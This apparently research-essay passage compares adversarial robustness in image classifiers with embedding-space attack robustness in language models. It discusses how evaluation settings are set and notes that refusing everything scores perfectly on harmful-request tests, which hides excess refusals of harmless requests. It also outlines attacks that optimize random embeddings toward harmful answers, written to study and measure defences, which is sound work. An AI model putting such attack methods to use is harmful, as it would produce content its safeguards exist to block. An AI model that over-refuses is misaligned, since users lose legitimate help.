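A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Photographs of one class vary in about 10 dimensions, while the images that an ordinary network confidently assigns to a class vary in about 3,060. The volume of a region typically grows exponentially with its dimension, so the network classifies vastly more images as cats than people would, and most of them look like noise. A region that fills nearly the whole space also comes close to every image, including images of dogs, so a small change to a dog image is enough to make the network classify it as a cat.

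Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that the more robust ones accepted lower-dimensional sets of images, though the dimension was still about 250 for the most robust. Some samples from these networks looked like horses, dogs or deer, mostly those from the classes with the lowest dimension. On this account, robust accuracy has stalled because adversarial training has removed only some of the excess dimensions, and further progress requires networks that accept about as narrow a set of images for each class as a person does.

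The figure of 3,060 is weaker evidence about the shape of the region than it seems. An ordinary network becomes confident after a very small change to the noise, so the samples are still almost pure noise, which has a dimension close to 3,072 by this measure. The high dimension and the short distance are therefore largely the same finding. A second measure, which gives only a lower bound, put the dimension at 500 or more, still far above its estimate of about 20 for photographs. We also can't tell from the correlation across networks whether a lower dimension causes robustness or results from it.

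Salvatore and colleagues leave language models to future work, but expect that an enormous number of nonsensical token sequences lead to any given next token. One could start from random embeddings, optimize them until the model is very likely to give a particular harmful answer, and measure how the optimized embeddings vary. The clipped-input attacks come close to this, since they need no request and can start from random vectors. They often succeeded, which suggests that the regions of embedding space that produce harmful answers are large, but nobody measured the dimension of these regions. If CAT or LAT reduced that dimension only slightly, we would have reason to expect the image plateau in language models too.

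### Why the scores are hard to compare

The image classifier results are meaningful because 98 classifiers were tested on the same images, with the same norm ball and attacks. Language model researchers have not agreed on any of these. The radius is 5% to 10% of the average embedding length in CAT, an absolute length of 6 at the hidden layers in one LAT experiment, and ten million in DAT. The choice of layers and the number of steps also vary. A robust accuracy of 75% is therefore hard to interpret until researchers use the same settings.

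The test sets for language models are also much smaller. A robust accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of less than one point when measured on 10,000 pictures, but about 13 points when measured on 40 requests. The record on CIFAR-10 now rises by one to three points at a time. Detecting a three-point difference between two language models at similar success rates would take around 1,600 requests for each, assuming that their failures are independent. Tests with 40 requests therefore can't show whether progress of that size is continuing or has stopped.

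Software errors also affect measured attack success. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing language models, corrects mistakes in how existing programs filter tokens, format chats and generate answers in batches. These corrections alone raised attack success rates by up to 28%, which is more than the CIFAR-10 record has moved since 2019. Scoring a chatbot's answers also depends on a judge, whereas an image classifier's prediction only has to be compared with the label. Wan and colleagues found that judges can disagree widely about the same answers. *AdversariaLLM* provides standard versions of 13 judges from earlier research, which makes tests easier to repeat but does not make the judges accurate.

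The training also differs. The best CIFAR-10 classifiers are trained adversarially from the start, on hundreds of millions of images, while CAT and LAT briefly fine-tune a model that has already learned nearly everything without an attacker. If such a model stops improving, the cause could be the short fine-tuning rather than a limit on robustness. Pretrained image networks are a closer comparison. Huang and colleagues adapted them to ImageNet with adversarial training, and their best network reached 56.4% robust accuracy at a radius of 4/255, not far below the record of 62.1%. So starting from a pretrained network doesn't prevent fairly high robustness, at least when the adversarial training covers a large dataset.

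*Position* (2025), a paper subtitled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress", argues that adversarial problems for language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the earlier ones for image classifiers. The point about evaluation seems right for jailbreaks in general. Robustness inside a norm ball is partly an exception, because researchers could already standardize the model, layer, radius and attack, leaving only the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded as a serious difficulty.

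### Will language models inherit the plateau?

The trade-off between robustness and usefulness is one reason to think they do. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers on the leaderboard are on average 12 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary classifier, and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design. Language models also become less useful, sometimes much less, as when CAT cut Mistral's win rate from 91% to 16%. But this trade-off need not be permanent. Between 2017 and 2024, the record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 31 points, while the record holder's clean accuracy also rose, from 87.1% to 93.6%.

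Successful attacks with no size limit are weaker evidence of a plateau, because such attacks also succeed against any useful image classifier. They show that a model can still write harmful answers, but they don't measure how robust it could become to perturbations of bounded norm.

The main reason to expect language models to do better than image classifiers is that deciding whether to refuse is a simpler task than classifying an image. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, and its record robust accuracy is 44.8%, compared with 75.3% for CIFAR-10 at the same radius. Part of the gap comes from CIFAR-100 having fewer training images per class, but finer distinctions probably make robustness harder too. A chatbot's choice between helping and refusing is much coarser. The spam and film-review classifiers, which also have only two possible outputs, became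 very robust to suffixes, though a ten-token suffix gives an attacker far less freedom than a norm ball does.

A chatbot can also refuse when it is unsure, while an image classifier has to name a class. This makes the usual scores misleading, because a chatbot that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests, whereas a classifier that always answers "cat" gets only 10% on CIFAR-10. A plateau could therefore appear as a limit on how many harmless requests a robust model can answer, even if attack success falls to zero.

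A fairer comparison would average the share of harmful requests a model resists under attack and the share of harmless requests it answers. A model that refuses everything would score 50%. In the *MixAT* experiments, where the harmless requests are written to sound dangerous, Llama 3 8B scores 54% before MixAT training and 57.5% after, so extra refusals of harmless requests offset nearly all of its added robustness. Zephyr rises from 49% to 80%.
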